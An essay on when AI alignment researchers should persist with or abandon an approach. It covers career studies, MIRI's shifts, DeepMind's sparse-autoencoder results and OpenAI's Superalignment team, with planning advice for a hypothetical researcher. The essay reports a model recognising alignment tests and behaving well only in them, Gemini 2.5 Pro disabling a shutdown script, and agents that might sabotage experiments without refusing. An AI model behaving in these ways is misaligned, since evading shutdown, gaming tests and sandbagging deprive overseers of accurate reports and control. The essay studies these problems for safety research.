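Persistence also affects other people in a field. Researchers have found little evidence that older scientists are slower to accept revolutionary ideas, despite the physicist Max Planck's remark that a new scientific truth triumphs because its opponents eventually die. Senior geologists accepted the theory of moving continents sooner than their juniors did. But leading scientists might hold back ordinary progress in a less obvious way.

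In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin identified 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research. They compared 3,076 small subfields that had lost one of these scientists with about 31,000 similar subfields whose leading scientists had survived.

After a star scientist died, their former co-authors published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield, while everyone else published 8.6% more. The co-authors had written only about a tenth of the papers, so the total rose by about 5%, an increase that could be due to chance. The others' additional papers were unusually good, at least by citations. The number of their papers in the most cited 1% rose by about 38%, while the number in the least cited quarter did not rise. Most of these people came from other subfields and had not been the star's competitors.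 They brought newer ideas to the subfield's main questions.

The stars had rarely kept outsiders away on purpose. In their last five years, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that judge NIH grants, and another three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were reluctant to challenge a famous figure. More outsiders arrived when the star had been especially eminent. Fewer seem to have arrived where the remaining researchers were a close-knit group or had influence over funding, although some of these differences could be chance.

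The newcomers did not publish more papers overall, because they wrote fewer in the subfields they came from. Azoulay and colleagues therefore decline to say whether science as a whole gained. They also note that a dominant figure may help a young field by keeping people to shared methods, and that the hope of becoming one may encourage scientists to take risks. They didn't measure whether the stars were stubborn, or wrong about anything. But the results suggest that a prominent person's commitment can set back other people's work, if they stay away from questions they could have answered well. Noor has no followers, so the field loses little besides her own time when she persists. A field of a few hundred people would lose more from a famous researcher's persistence.

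### What citations leave out

All of these studies measure success mainly by citations, which follow attention. A researcher's citation rank at a conference can fall because her work got worse or because reviewers and readers now prefer something else, and Bao and colleagues say they can't fully separate these causes. Rankings also can't show whether a whole field has improved, since the average percentile rank is always 50.

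Correct ideas often get attention late. *Quantifying Evidence for Competing Biomedical Hypotheses* describes a method for counting how often two terms appear together in published abstracts. By this count, ulcers were not linked more strongly to bacterial infection than to stress until 2001, seven years after doctors officially accepted the bacterial theory. Lykoudis, who treated ulcers correctly, would score close to zero on measures of attention. Wrong work can also get attention. In 2024 *Nature* retracted a 2006 paper on amyloid because of manipulated images, after other researchers had cited it more than 2,000 times.

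Citations are probably a worse measure of success in alignment than in other fields, because citations and credit for being first can go to methods that work only on today's models. A careful demonstration that a popular approach fails might prevent a disaster and still get less attention than the approach did. And if researchers keep several approaches going as insurance, the ones that turn out not to be needed will look like failures in a citation count, even though keeping them was sensible.

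None of these studies recorded what the scientists believed. In the data, a researcher who kept to her old methods because she was 90% sure of them looks the same as one who was 20% sure of them but thought somebody should work on them. The data are therefore evidence about what people like Noor should work on, but not much evidence about how confident they should be. The three historical cases provide slightly more evidence about confidence, but only because the people involved became famous enough for someone to ask what they believed.

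## Alignment bets that were kept, changed or dropped

Alignment research is too young to have career data like these, but some groups have published what they expected from a bet, what came of it and why they changed course. We can ask whether people left an approach because they had learned something or only because they had lost patience, using the records of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Google DeepMind's interpretability team and OpenAI's Superalignment team.

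### MIRI's mathematics

MIRI has changed its main activity more often than its reputation for stubbornness suggests. Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky decided this was wrong, and by about 2003 MIRI was working on alignment. According to its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (MIRI, 2024), it turned to agent foundations in 2013, and in 2017 moved most of its effort to a new programme that involved more engineering.

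The 2017 programme aimed to find an alternative to the training methods behind today's neural networks, a way of building AI that people could understand from the start. In *2018 Update*, Nate Soares, who ran MIRI, wrote that none of his colleagues expected the research to die soon, and that some hoped it would open a way to attack every basic alignment problem (Soares, 2018). He wanted "deconfusion", the ability to think about a topic without accidentally talking nonsense. He admitted that, for the moment, people had to judge such progress mostly by abstract arguments, with little support from demonstrations.

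Each year from 2015 to 2017, MIRI predicted how much progress it would make in each of five areas, on a scale from 1 to 5, and later rated the progress it had made. MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018) gives both sets of numbers. Eight of the fifteen predictions were exactly right, four were too low and three were too high. Few research groups keep a record like this. But MIRI rated its own work, and a 5 meant that it had found an important result, which might not bring safe AI any closer. The ratings also left out research that MIRI didn't expect to publish soon.

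That exclusion mattered more after MIRI decided in 2018 to keep most new results private. Among the reasons Soares gave were that insights into alignment might also help people build more powerful AI, and that researchers said they thought more freely when they knew nobody outside would see their ideas. He accepted that MIRI would lose scientific feedback and that donors would find it harder to judge the work. The policy also prevented outsiders from tracking whether MIRI's biggest bet was succeeding.

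In December 2019 MIRI reported steady progress but disappointing concrete results on a research project. A year later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. He couldn't tell whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard or the theory was flawed. He wanted to stop partly because the field was working to a deadline, and he thought people whose work is going too slowly should give up and look for something with a real chance. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the project and others began exploring.

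MIRI's decision to leave the programme looks like updating, because it had given the work three years, compared another year of it with other uses of the time, and let people who still had hope carry on. But it hadn't published a stopping condition, so nobody can check whether it left at the point it would have chosen at the start.

Critics in the field complained instead that MIRI didn't switch to anything most other researchers considered promising. When its own approach stalled, it remained just as pessimistic about methods for aligning neural networks. This was consistent, since one approach's failure is no reason to think better of the others. But its pessimism was also a prediction, and MIRI was spending more than $7 million a year, so it could have afforded to test it for a few months. MIRI's answer is that most of the field works on topics "orthogonal to the core difficulties", so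 good results on existing models wouldn't have impressed it. That may be right, but it also means that hardly any experiment possible at the time would have changed MIRI's mind.

In 2023 MIRI began to prioritize policy and communications over research. It had lost hope that anyone would find technical solutions in time, partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of its staff had expected. The public and policymakers had also taken the idea of extinction from AI more seriously than MIRI had predicted. MIRI now tries to persuade governments to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. It committed to these efforts despite calling them "very unlikely to save us", because every other plan it knew looked worse. In its end-of-year update (2024), MIRI repeated that alignment research had gone far too slowly to prevent disaster.

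In a footnote to the strategy update, a MIRI colleague named Lisa disagreed, writing that research was MIRI's greater advantage in the medium to long term and that technical arguments aimed at government advisers and AI companies would do more than public outreach.

A reader of the update thought that MIRI had given up on conceptual research too soon. The reader estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried to form an original approach to alignment, and that many of them shared the same basic ideas. Physicists, for example, searched for the ether for decades because they all assumed absolute rest, and progress came quickly once Einstein dropped the assumption. Suppose there was a 50% chance that the shared ideas were sound and, if so, that each of fifteen attempts had a 10% chance of success. After fifteen failures, the chance that the ideas are sound falls to about 17%. The failures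 are strong evidence against those ideas but very little evidence about what people with different ideas could do.

The reader makes a good case for funding people who think differently from MIRI, but the argument is weaker on timelines. The reader thought a solution was possible within ten years, and in a poll of most MIRI researchers that autumn, the median forecast for human-level AI was nine years away. Forecast timelines have since become much shorter.

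MIRI has changed its activities quickly but has been slow to change its view that alignment is extremely hard and that present methods miss the point. It wants the halt to last until humanity's knowledge, and its justified confidence in that knowledge, have "drastically changed", but nobody could apply this as a test. One commenter worried about what would happen if apparent progress came soon, since most people couldn't tell whether it was real. A reply said that MIRI should say what it thinks anyway, and that people should trust it less on other topics if alignment turns out to be easier than it says. That puts MIRI's reputation at stake, but it doesn't specify what would show that MIRI was wrong.

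### Sparse autoencoders and full understanding

Interpretability researchers had much more data to learn from. As a neural network processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller system that represents each list as a mixture of a few "features" from a large dictionary, then approximately rebuilds the list from them. Researchers hoped the features would be the network's own concepts, in a form people could read. Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on the method. It mainly measured how accurately the features rebuilt the activations, and later admitted it didn't know what a given amount of error meant.

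Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders on a task that did not involve reading their features. They reasoned that if sparse autoencoders were ever going to serve ambitious purposes, they should already make something new possible. The task was to detect users with harmful intentions, including users who disguised their requests with "jailbreaks", wording meant to get past a model's refusals. The team compared sparse autoencoders with a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the raw activations and learns the weights from labelled examples. They predicted that a detector using only a few readable features would work better on unfamiliar jailbreaks, because it would be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in the examples.

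The prediction failed. Linear probes were nearly perfect, even on kinds of jailbreak that weren't in their training data. A detector using one autoencoder feature couldn't fit even the training examples. A detector using about twenty features did well on familiar data but clearly worse on unfamiliar jailbreaks. Retraining the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap. Probes also did worse on activations reconstructed by the autoencoders than on the originals, so the autoencoders were probably discarding information the task needed. The features did help the team notice that the harmful and harmless examples in its data differed in formatting, although the team thought it could have found this flaw without them.

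Smith and colleagues didn't change course on this result alone. Other groups had found that sparse autoencoders did poorly at steering models and at removing knowledge from them. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple baselines could match them at several probing tasks where the autoencoders had looked promising. The two probing studies are less independent than they look, since Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, were authors of both. But the poor results were consistent, and the researchers had invested in the method, so they had reason to want better ones. The follow-up post *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* also warns that accuracy at rebuilding activations may be a poor guide to usefulness.

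DeepMind's team then made sparse autoencoders a lower priority, though it didn't call them useless. It said it might return to them if someone made significant progress on their main flaws or if it found an especially promising direction. Of the decisions described here, this one comes closest to what a forecaster would recommend. The team wrote down why it expected success, compared the method with a simple alternative, reported that it had been wrong, and said roughly what would make it return to the method. The weak point is its assumption that a method that will eventually be very useful should already be useful, which isn't true of methods that develop slowly.

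Later in 2025 the team gave up the larger ambition of reverse-engineering models completely. Nanda had already told the interviewer Rob Wiblin in July that he no longer hoped to do this. In December, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommended choosing problems that matter for safety and checking progress on "proxy tasks", which are measurable tasks on today's models that stand in for a goal concerning future ones.

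*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) takes its main example from Anthropic, whose model Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in 0% of alignment tests. The model had learned to recognise tests and behave well in them. Researchers used one pair of contrasting prompts to find the direction in its activations that corresponded to "this is a test". When they subtracted that direction, the misbehaviour rate rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better, and Nanda took this as support for trying simple methods first. The DeepMind team noted that the subtracted direction might also have contained ideas about misbehaviour, which would confound the result, but it didn't think this had happened.

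The team also recommends time limits. Internally it aims to find out within two weeks whether a direction is working, and it advises extending a project that has no proxy task at most once. It answers the objection "Aren't you just giving up?" with "Maybe?", because it has given up on complete reverse-engineering but not on making advanced AI go well. It concedes that undirected research might produce more of the biggest discoveries and thinks some of the field should do it. But it says persevering with great ideas is easier than working out which ideas are great, and researchers already do more curiosity-driven work than they should.

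One commenter replied that the most important breakthroughs almost never start with a plan for impact. Newton and Darwin, the commenter argued, couldn't have predicted how their theories would change the world, and would have done worse under pressure to produce something useful within ten years. This is a fair warning about what proxy tasks can miss, but it is weaker as advice because it considers only scientists who succeeded, and neither man was working to a deadline.

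The DeepMind document contains better evidence for the commenter's side. At Anthropic, a project supervised by Jack Lindsey began with the vague question "What is the Assistant?", meaning the character that a chatbot plays. The researchers tried things for a month or two without a definite goal before they found a direction in the activations that seemed to represent that character. A strict two-week limit might have ended the project. DeepMind argues that most researchers shouldn't copy this approach because Lindsey's team has unusually good judgement and early access to new models. That may be true, but any researchers who think they have good judgement can claim the same exception.

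Defenders of full understanding answered within days, in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. In *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a later critic argues that the two aims can't be judged by the same measure. Interpretability tools take a lot of resources, and if researchers keep only those that beat simple methods on a task, they will end up with tools that score well but explain little. The critic's example is a newer technique that describes a model's activations in ordinary sentences. Nobody can trace which part of the activations led to a description, and the system writing it may invent thoughts the model never had.

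In 2026 the two sides were still arguing, mostly about what should count as progress. DeepMind has said it would be impressed by a complex method that verifiably beats simple ones on a task that matters. Anyone who rejects that measure needs another test that they could fail. One could be to explain the very small models in *AlgZoo*, a collection posted in January 2026 of models that nobody had interpreted, each with fewer than 1,500 parameters. If people who aim at full understanding can't explain networks that small after a fair attempt, they should become less confident about networks billions of times larger. Noor could set herself the same test.

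### OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023. The team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, aimed to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligent AI within four years, and OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. The plan was to build an AI system about as good as a human alignment researcher and then have many copies do the research. OpenAI's standard for success was evidence that convinced other experts the problem was solved.

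The first major result came in December 2023. People will one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. To imitate this, the team used a weak model, at about the level of GPT-2, to train the much stronger GPT-4. On language tasks, the trained model performed at a level between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which was better than the weak model but well below what GPT-4 could do when trained on correct answers. The result was encouraging, but the team said that it didn't solve the problem.

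Five months later Sutskever and Leike left, and OpenAI dissolved the team and spread its work across other groups. Leike said publicly that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about priorities for some time, that his team had struggled to get computing power, and that safety had taken second place to products. He moved to Anthropic to continue the same line of research.

OpenAI's Superalignment project was planned for four years but lasted ten months because the people doing the research didn't control the resources. Nobody had shown that the approach was failing, and the researchers hadn't lost their conviction, since Jan Leike still had his when he left. Anyone who studies dropped approaches to learn which ideas were bad therefore needs to know who dropped them. MIRI's 2017 programme ended because the people who had thought of it lost hope, which is much stronger evidence against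 the idea.

### Why the older arguments fit badly

The case for tenacity comes from physics, chemistry and medicine, where researchers could eventually observe what they cared about, such as whether ulcers healed. Alignment researchers depend on proxies, which can become unreliable without anyone noticing as models become more capable. Sonnet 4.5's score improved partly because the model had become better at recognising tests. DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches only models that openly reason "I should lie now". It would do very well on a benchmark but miss any model that lied strategically.

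Alignment researchers may face a date after which an answer would be useless, which physicists and doctors seldom had to worry about. MIRI and DeepMind both used this possible deadline to justify leaving an approach. DeepMind gives extra weight to work that could be useful if advanced AI arrives in two to five years, while MIRI concluded that technical work needs governments to give it more time. A short deadline isn't enough to choose an approach, because people also need a view on what today's methods can do.

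DeepMind thinks the first dangerous systems will probably resemble today's language models. Most experimental alignment work depends on a similar assumption, just as the 10 to 20 theorists shared many of their starting ideas. Rival schools in physics could check each other because they began from different assumptions. If several alignment methods succeed on language models, the results may look like independent confirmation even though they all depend on the same assumption.

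Alignment differs most from the science Lakatos described in the consequences of a mistake. Lakatos worried that scientists would abandon good theories too early. Keeping a bad theory seemed less serious, because later tests would expose it and the main loss would be wasted work. In alignment, a company may use a bad method to decide that a system is safe, and the failure may show only after people already rely on the system.

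Suppose Noor's approach has a 20% chance of working on much more capable models. It has a 90% chance of passing every test she can run today if it will work on those models, and a 50% chance if it won't. Passing them all would raise its chance of working only to about 31%. That would be a good reason for her to keep working on it, but a very poor reason for anyone to release a powerful model that relies on it. A researcher can be stubborn about working on a method and still be strict about when to trust it, and alignment needs both more than physics did.

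### Research agents as cheap explorers

AI research agents, which plan and run experiments on their own, now do part of the work that Superalignment hoped to automate. Google DeepMind says one success of interpretability is that researchers have made some investigations systematic enough for agents to carry out. It also suggests training a hidden goal into a model and having agents that don't know the goal try to find it.

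These agents cost little compared with months of a researcher's time, but they aren't cheap. A researcher who spent £1,000 a day on them would use up one of the smallest Alignment Project grants in 50 days. For people who can afford them, agents make exploring more worthwhile because they allow more trials in the time left. Idris could have someone try approach B this week instead of spending four months on it.

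However, he would learn less from an agent's failure than from his own. He gives B a 40% chance of being sound, and a project in it succeeds 80% of the time if it is and 20% if it isn't. If he does the project himself and it fails, his credence should fall to about 14%. If an agent that does the work properly only half the time, and otherwise gets nowhere, fails at it, his credence should fall only to about 31%, because the agent is often to blame. A genuine success should raise his credence to about 73%, whether he or the agent did the project. He would need three or four failed attempts by agents to learn as much as from one failure of his own.

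Even this assumes that the agents fail independently. Copies of one model tend to get stuck at the same places, so all four may fail for the same reason.

Agents may also do a task badly for reasons unrelated to its difficulty. DeepMind's team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro, while solving a set of maths problems, sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished. The model couldn't both finish the problems and accept the shutdown, and it always complied once the prompt said that the shutdown came first. A more worrying possibility is that an agent that objects to an experiment will do it badly without openly refusing, and the researchers will see only a failed trial.

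Agents like that would make alignment approaches look worse than they are, and some approaches more than others. Noor's experiments would be at particular risk, because she trains models to lie so that she can test whether her tools catch them. An agent that objects to this might do the work badly and report that her tools don't work. If she had agents test both her approach and a less unsettling one, hers could do worse for reasons unrelated to interpretability. Eddy Palmer's search for stomach bacteria had a similar weakness, since his stain would have missed any that were there.

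Researchers can guard against this with a control. Before trusting a negative result, Noor could give the agents a version of the task that she knows has a solution, described in the same words, and see how often they find it. If they nearly always do, their failures elsewhere are some evidence for the negative result. She could also reproduce the obstacles they report, which takes much less time than repeating the whole project.

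Controls won't remove another bias, towards ideas that show results quickly. Agents that can finish short tasks can test many techniques for adjusting a model, but they can't yet tell Noor whether three more years of reverse-engineering would be worthwhile. In theoretical work, how much AI helps depends on how well people have defined the problem. Soares wrote in 2018 that "precisely naming a problem is half the battle". AI systems have become very good at proving precisely stated theorems, so a definition of "agent" that took researchers months to examine by hand may now take days. People still have to propose a definition worth examining, and a failed proof won't show whether the definition was wrong or merely the wrong one to start with.

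## How a researcher can commit and stay calibrated

Noor wants to work on reverse-engineering full-time and still give it a 20% chance. Some people in alignment doubt that anyone can keep this up. They argued about it in the comments under *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* on the forum LessWrong. A critic had urged MIRI's staff to talk more with people who disagreed with them, and a defender of MIRI, who did not work there, thought this advice could do harm.

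The defender accepted that it makes sense to collect other people's opinions on subjects one hasn't studied, but argued that alignment researchers need high confidence in their own models of the problem. Otherwise, the defender said, doubt will make them stop halfway through an idea to multiply together the probabilities of its assumptions, or to wonder what a clever person who rejects one of them might know.

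The critic replied that this wasn't true for everyone. The critic often thought through the details of exotic hypotheticals without believing them, and was wary of any plan that required people to deceive themselves. If a researcher couldn't work without belief, it would be better to suspend doubt for a while than to adopt a lasting conviction and stop talking to people with other views.

The defender answered that nobody was proposing self-deception, which does harm on average and helps only unpredictably. In the defender's view, real confidence comes from building a detailed model of the parts of a problem and how they affect each other. If the model captures some of the problem, its builder can see that it does. After that, the mere fact that other researchers disagree should count for nothing, because arguments should be judged regardless of who makes them. This looks like self-deception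 to an outsider, but the defender thought the difference was obvious to the person building the model.

If an idea needs four independent assumptions and Noor gives each a 70% chance, the chance that all four are true is about 24%. She needs that figure when she decides whether to spend a year on the idea. She doesn't need it while she is working out what would follow if all four were true, so she can calculate it on one day and ignore it on the others.

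The defender is right that detailed work can justify confidence only in the part of the problem that the model covers. Noor could be 95% sure she knows how one small network stores a planted lie and 20% sure that her tools would catch a lie in a much more capable network. The 95% is enough to plan tomorrow's experiment. Nobody can build and check a detailed model of a system that doesn't exist yet, so she can't raise the 20% to 95% in the same way.

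I would not rely on how a view feels from the inside either. The biochemists Jones discusses, on both sides of their dispute, thought their own views came from the experiments. When two researchers with equally detailed models reach opposite conclusions, at least one model is wrong, and the researcher who holds it may feel just as sure. Disagreement should also carry some weight until Noor has heard the reasons for it. The critic pointed out that someone who holds a view has probably seen more of the evidence for it than against it, so Noor will find more that is new to her in a good book by an opponent than in one by someone who agrees with her.

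A theoretical researcher in the same discussion reported spending more than 90% of their research time producing ideas and the rest choosing between them. The researcher found it helpful to produce ideas with people who shared most of their assumptions, since someone who disputes everything can keep a conversation stuck on the basics. Understanding views far from their own mattered much more for choosing between ideas, such as rival forecasts of AI progress. The researcher thought that disagreement among equally clever people was a reason not to be very confident, but often acted just as a confident person would. This is only one person's account, but it is evidence that some researchers can work this way.

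### Does optimism beyond the evidence help?

Even if a researcher can manage without inflated confidence, she might do better with it. In *Grit*, the philosophers Morton and Paul (2019) examine why some people persevere with a hard goal while others with similar talent and luck give up. They think weak willpower is often the wrong explanation. A doctoral student who leaves academia after several rejections has lost confidence that more effort will succeed, not given in to temptation. She may be reasoning well, because most people who are rejected that often never get the career they wanted.

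Sometimes, though, people lose confidence for bad reasons. Morton and Paul suggest that someone in a minority in her field may take that as a sign that people like her don't succeed there, although it is weak evidence about her own ability. They also describe an experiment by Zachary Estes and Sydney Felker on spatial reasoning tests, where men usually score higher than women. The difference more or less disappeared when everyone had to answer every question, apparently because less confident people had been skipping questions they could have got right. This is good evidence that too little confidence can harm performance, but the remedy was a rule against skipping, which worked whether or not anyone became more confident.

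Studies of overconfident people are harder to interpret. David Hirshleifer, Angie Low and Siew Hong Teoh compared large American companies between 1993 and 2003. They classed chief executives as overconfident partly based on whether they kept share options they could have cashed in at a good profit. Companies with overconfident chief executives got more patents, and more citations to them, for the same research spending, but only in innovative industries. Some of these executives may have kept their options because they knew their companies were good. The others may have done well by taking more risks, which a calibrated person can also do when the potential reward is large enough.

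Inventors who work alone seem to do much worse. Thomas Åstebro studied a Canadian programme that graded inventions on their commercial prospects. Of 411 that received the lowest grade, five reached the market and none succeeded. Nearly half of the inventors who heard that their project was hopeless carried on, and on average they doubled their losses before they stopped. Noor is more like these inventors than like the chief executive of a company with many projects, because she has only one project and would lose years if it failed.

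In his 1986 talk "You and Your Research", the mathematician Richard Hamming said that great scientists believe a theory enough to go ahead with it and doubt it enough to notice its faults. He was drawing on successful scientists he had known, so the talk has the same survivorship problem as other accounts of famous careers. But his advice doesn't require overconfidence, because a researcher who gives a theory a 20% chance of being right can still pursue it and notice its faults.

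Morton and Paul grant that positive illusions have some benefits but warn that they can undermine themselves. A runner who is certain she will finish a marathon has little reason to check her training. Likewise, if Noor were certain her tools worked, she would have little reason to look closely at the models they missed.

People can also stay motivated without a high estimate of success. In *Replacing Guilt*, his essays on motivation, Soares recommends an attitude he calls "confidence all the way up". He says it got him to try new things while other people complained about uncertainty, and let him treat repeated failures as data and training. This is confidence in how he will deal with failure, so he can have it and still expect to fail quite often. In *Hope as a Source of Grit* (2022, abstract on PhilArchive), Catherine Rioux argues that hope of bringing something about by one's own efforts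 can also sustain perseverance. She describes this hope as partly a matter of attention and of being more willing to take risks. On that view, Noor could focus on the one-in-five chance without overestimating it as one in two.

### The price of starting too high

Suppose three researchers join approach B, the newer of Idris's two options. A project on it fails 80% of the time if the central idea is unsound and 20% of the time if it is sound, so each failure divides the odds that the idea is sound by four. The researchers see the same failures but start with different credences.

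| Failures in a row | Starts at 40% | Starts at 90% | Starts at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 90% | 99% |
| 1 | 14% | 69% | 96% |
| 2 | 4% | 36% | 86% |
| 3 | 1% | 12% | 61% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 3% | 28% |

Suppose three researchers start with 40%, 90% and 99% credence in a new approach, and each works on it only while their credence is above 50%. The first never starts, the second leaves after two failures, and the third leaves after four. So it seems that anyone who wants the approach to get four tries should hire people who are nearly certain of it.

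But the researcher at 40% can decide in advance to leave only when her failures outnumber her successes by four, which means after four projects if they all fail. She will then do exactly the same work as the researcher who started at 99% and leave on the same day. If a student asks her about B after the first failure, she will say 14%, while the other researcher would say 96%.

Deciding openly how many projects to try also lets her ask whether four is the right number. After two failures she thinks there is a 4% chance that B's idea is sound, so she gives the next project about a 22% chance of success, compared with 50% in approach A. Unless a success in B would be worth far more, she should have planned on one or two tries. Four would make sense if she expected the first two to fail because she was still learning the methods. The researcher who is 99% confident can't do this calculation,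 because his estimates all look good to him until he is about to leave.

Inflated belief is also very hard to set at the right level. To leave after four failures, a researcher has to start with a belief between about 98.5% and 99.6%. At 98% they leave after three, and at 99.7% they stay for a fifth attempt. Nobody can adjust a feeling that finely. Anyone who knew that four was the right number could write down that limit instead of inflating their belief.

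Morton and Paul look for a position between these two researchers. They think evidence often leaves room for more than one reasonable response, and that someone who has committed to a goal may reasonably require stronger evidence before she loses confidence. But they also say that some gritty people are deluded and ought to quit. The philosopher Marušić (2022) objects in *No Grit Without Freedom* that their view has trouble reconciling how a person should deliberate before she commits with how she should deliberate afterwards.

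Noor's case shows the difficulty. Suppose she and a friend start with the same opinion of reverse-engineering and read about the same three failed experiments. The friend, who is thinking of joining, concludes that the approach has a 5% chance. Noor, who has already joined, is allowed to conclude 12%. Yet she knows that she would think 5% if she hadn't joined, and that joining didn't change the neural networks. A funder who asked them both would get two different estimates based on the same evidence.

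Her commitment can instead affect how long she stays with the bet. She can judge the evidence by the same standards as her friend and say 5%, but stay until the end of the period she chose at the start, because she chose it knowing that bad months would come. Morton and Paul want this kind of protection for much the same reason as Buchak, so that people can finish long and difficult projects.

### What to write down at the start

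Noor needs to write her predictions down, because she will remember them as better than they were. Hamming mentioned in his talk that Darwin wrote down every fact that seemed to contradict his beliefs, because otherwise he would forget it.

She should begin by writing down two estimates, the 50% chance that the approach can work at all and the 40% chance that, if it can, she will get it working in time. Slow progress on software should lower only the 40%. A result suggesting that networks don't divide into understandable parts should lower the 50%. If she records only the combined 20%, she can't tell later which estimate the evidence changed.

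Before each big experiment, she can also write down how much each outcome would change her confidence in the bet, and check that the numbers are consistent. Suppose she is 50% confident, gives the experiment a 60% chance of going well, and thinks a good result would raise her confidence to 60%. Then a bad result has to lower it to 35%, because 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 35% = 50%. If she wants to write 48% for the bad result, the average is about 55%, so she already expects to become more confident before seeing any result. Tetlock's hedgehogs changed their beliefs much more after successes than after failures, and this check would have shown that imbalance in advance.

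How long a researcher commits to a bet should depend on how long it takes to get evidence that could change her mind. In Idris's approach, two failures lower a credence from 40% to 4%. If a failure were only twice as likely when the idea was unsound as when it was sound, the same drop would take four. Suppose a newcomer to reverse-engineering needs six months to learn the tools and then gets one such weak result every eight months. Four results would take her 38 months in all. With experiments as informative as Idris's, at the same pace, she would need only two results, or 22 months in all.

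This is a better way to choose a period than picking a round number of years. If that period is longer than she expects to have, she could look for a more decisive experiment, pay for AI agents to speed up the routine parts, or choose another approach.

During that period Noor shouldn't reconsider the decision every month, but she should be willing to reopen it. Morton and Paul discuss the philosopher Michael Bratman, who thinks people should be reluctant to reconsider a plan until the world turns out to differ in some relevant way from what they expected. So Noor might list a few events that would make her think again early, such as another group publishing a decisive result against her approach, or companies moving to a kind of AI that her tools can't read. She wouldn't list an ordinary bad experiment, because she expected some of those.

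Noor's stopping condition should be specific enough that someone who doubts her approach can tell whether it has been met. "Leave if progress is disappointing" is too vague. She could write that she will leave unless, by the end of June 2028, her tools correctly sort at least 15 of 20 models prepared by another group, some with a planted lie and some without.

Even a clear condition can give the wrong result by chance. If her tools are really right 80% of the time, they have a 20% chance of scoring below 15. If they are useless and do no better than a coin toss, they have a 2% chance of reaching it. She could lower the bar to 13. Then good tools would fail only about 3% of the time, but useless ones would pass about 13% of the time. The better bar depends on how many other people are working on the approach. If she is one of three, her leaving by mistake might end it, so 13 seems right. With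 fifty others, I would choose 15.

She could also ask for more models. With 40 models and a passing score of 27, good tools and useless ones would each get the wrong verdict less than 3% of the time. That might take the other group some weeks, a small loss compared with another year on a hopeless approach.

Before Noor tells anyone her 20% estimate, she should ask several people who know the field but don't work on her approach for theirs. If they hear her figure first, they will probably give estimates close to it. She should also ask them to predict the results of her next few experiments, because she can check those predictions soon, unlike forecasts about superhuman AI. A sceptic who predicts her results better than she does deserves more of her attention.

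Whom Noor asks matters more than how many people she asks. The defender of MIRI warned against seeking out disagreement to fill a quota, and recommended choosing people who probably know something the researcher doesn't. For Noor that could be someone who trains models for a living and knows what changes between versions, or a researcher who left interpretability. If she has already considered their reasons carefully, she needn't change her estimate much. If they all say 3% and can't fully explain why, she should still lower it to somewhat below 20%, since people often know more than they can put into an argument.

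Outside estimates can also raise a researcher's own estimate of her chances. If she has lost heart for one of the bad reasons Morton and Paul describe, her colleagues may rate her chances higher than she does.

The difference Noor makes can shrink even as her approach becomes more likely to succeed. Say it has a 15% chance of success without her and a 20% chance with her. Then five strong researchers join, and the figures become 23% and 24%. Her credence has gone up, but her own contribution has dropped from five percentage points to one. If she plans to leave only if the approach fails, she will stay. She should write down how many people work on the approach now, and reconsider her choice if that number doubles.

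A researcher's fit is harder to judge, since her project can fail because the idea is wrong, because she is the wrong person for it, or because she was unlucky. If other people are getting results with the same tools, her failures are weak evidence against the approach and stronger evidence about where she should work. She may talk others out of an approach they could have made work if she blames the idea for every failure, or leave a field where she is needed if she always blames herself.

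How long she commits should also depend on her circumstances. Morton and Paul suggest that people in poverty, or facing severe discrimination, may do better if they respond faster to bad news. The same applies, to a lesser degree, to a researcher whose visa or rent depends on her next paper. She has good reason to commit for a shorter period than a colleague with savings, even if they are equally confident in the approach. A funder could make a longer commitment reasonable by paying her for longer.

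### Leaving at the first setback, and never leaving

A researcher can break such a plan by quitting too early or by staying too long. For example, she might spend a year on reverse-engineering, get a bad result, move to debate, get another bad result, and then try agent foundations. After three years she would have learned three sets of methods without testing any of the approaches. Each move may have looked reasonable at the time, because she had just had a bad result with the old approach and hadn't yet tried the new one.

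People who leave like this often lower their estimate of how much success would matter, as well as their odds of success. Morton and Paul describe a doctoral student who gets negative feedback on her work and then decides that scholarship was never worth much, which they call sour grapes. An alignment researcher might similarly say "interpretability was never going to matter anyway". That might be true, but a failed experiment is no evidence for it, because the experiment tests whether the tools work, not whether working tools would help. If Noor wrote down at the start why success would matter, she can check whether any of those reasons has changed.

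Researchers who stay with a failed bet indefinitely usually have to find new reasons to continue. Suppose a researcher is building tools to detect whether a model is lying, and in June 2028 they sort 11 of 20 models correctly, about what a coin would do. The tools did find some interesting structure in the models they got wrong, so she writes a paper about it, which her colleagues like. By the autumn she is describing her project as an effort to map how networks organise information. By that description the project is going well, and she has said nothing false, but she has forgotten her original goal.

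Researchers sometimes change their aims for good reasons. DeepMind's interpretability team gave up on complete reverse-engineering and publicly explained why. Noor can test herself by asking whether she would have started the new project if she had no history with the old one, given the new project's odds and the projects competing with it. If so, she should treat it as a new research bet, with a new credence and date, and record the old one as a failure. If not, she has changed the goal to avoid leaving the old project.

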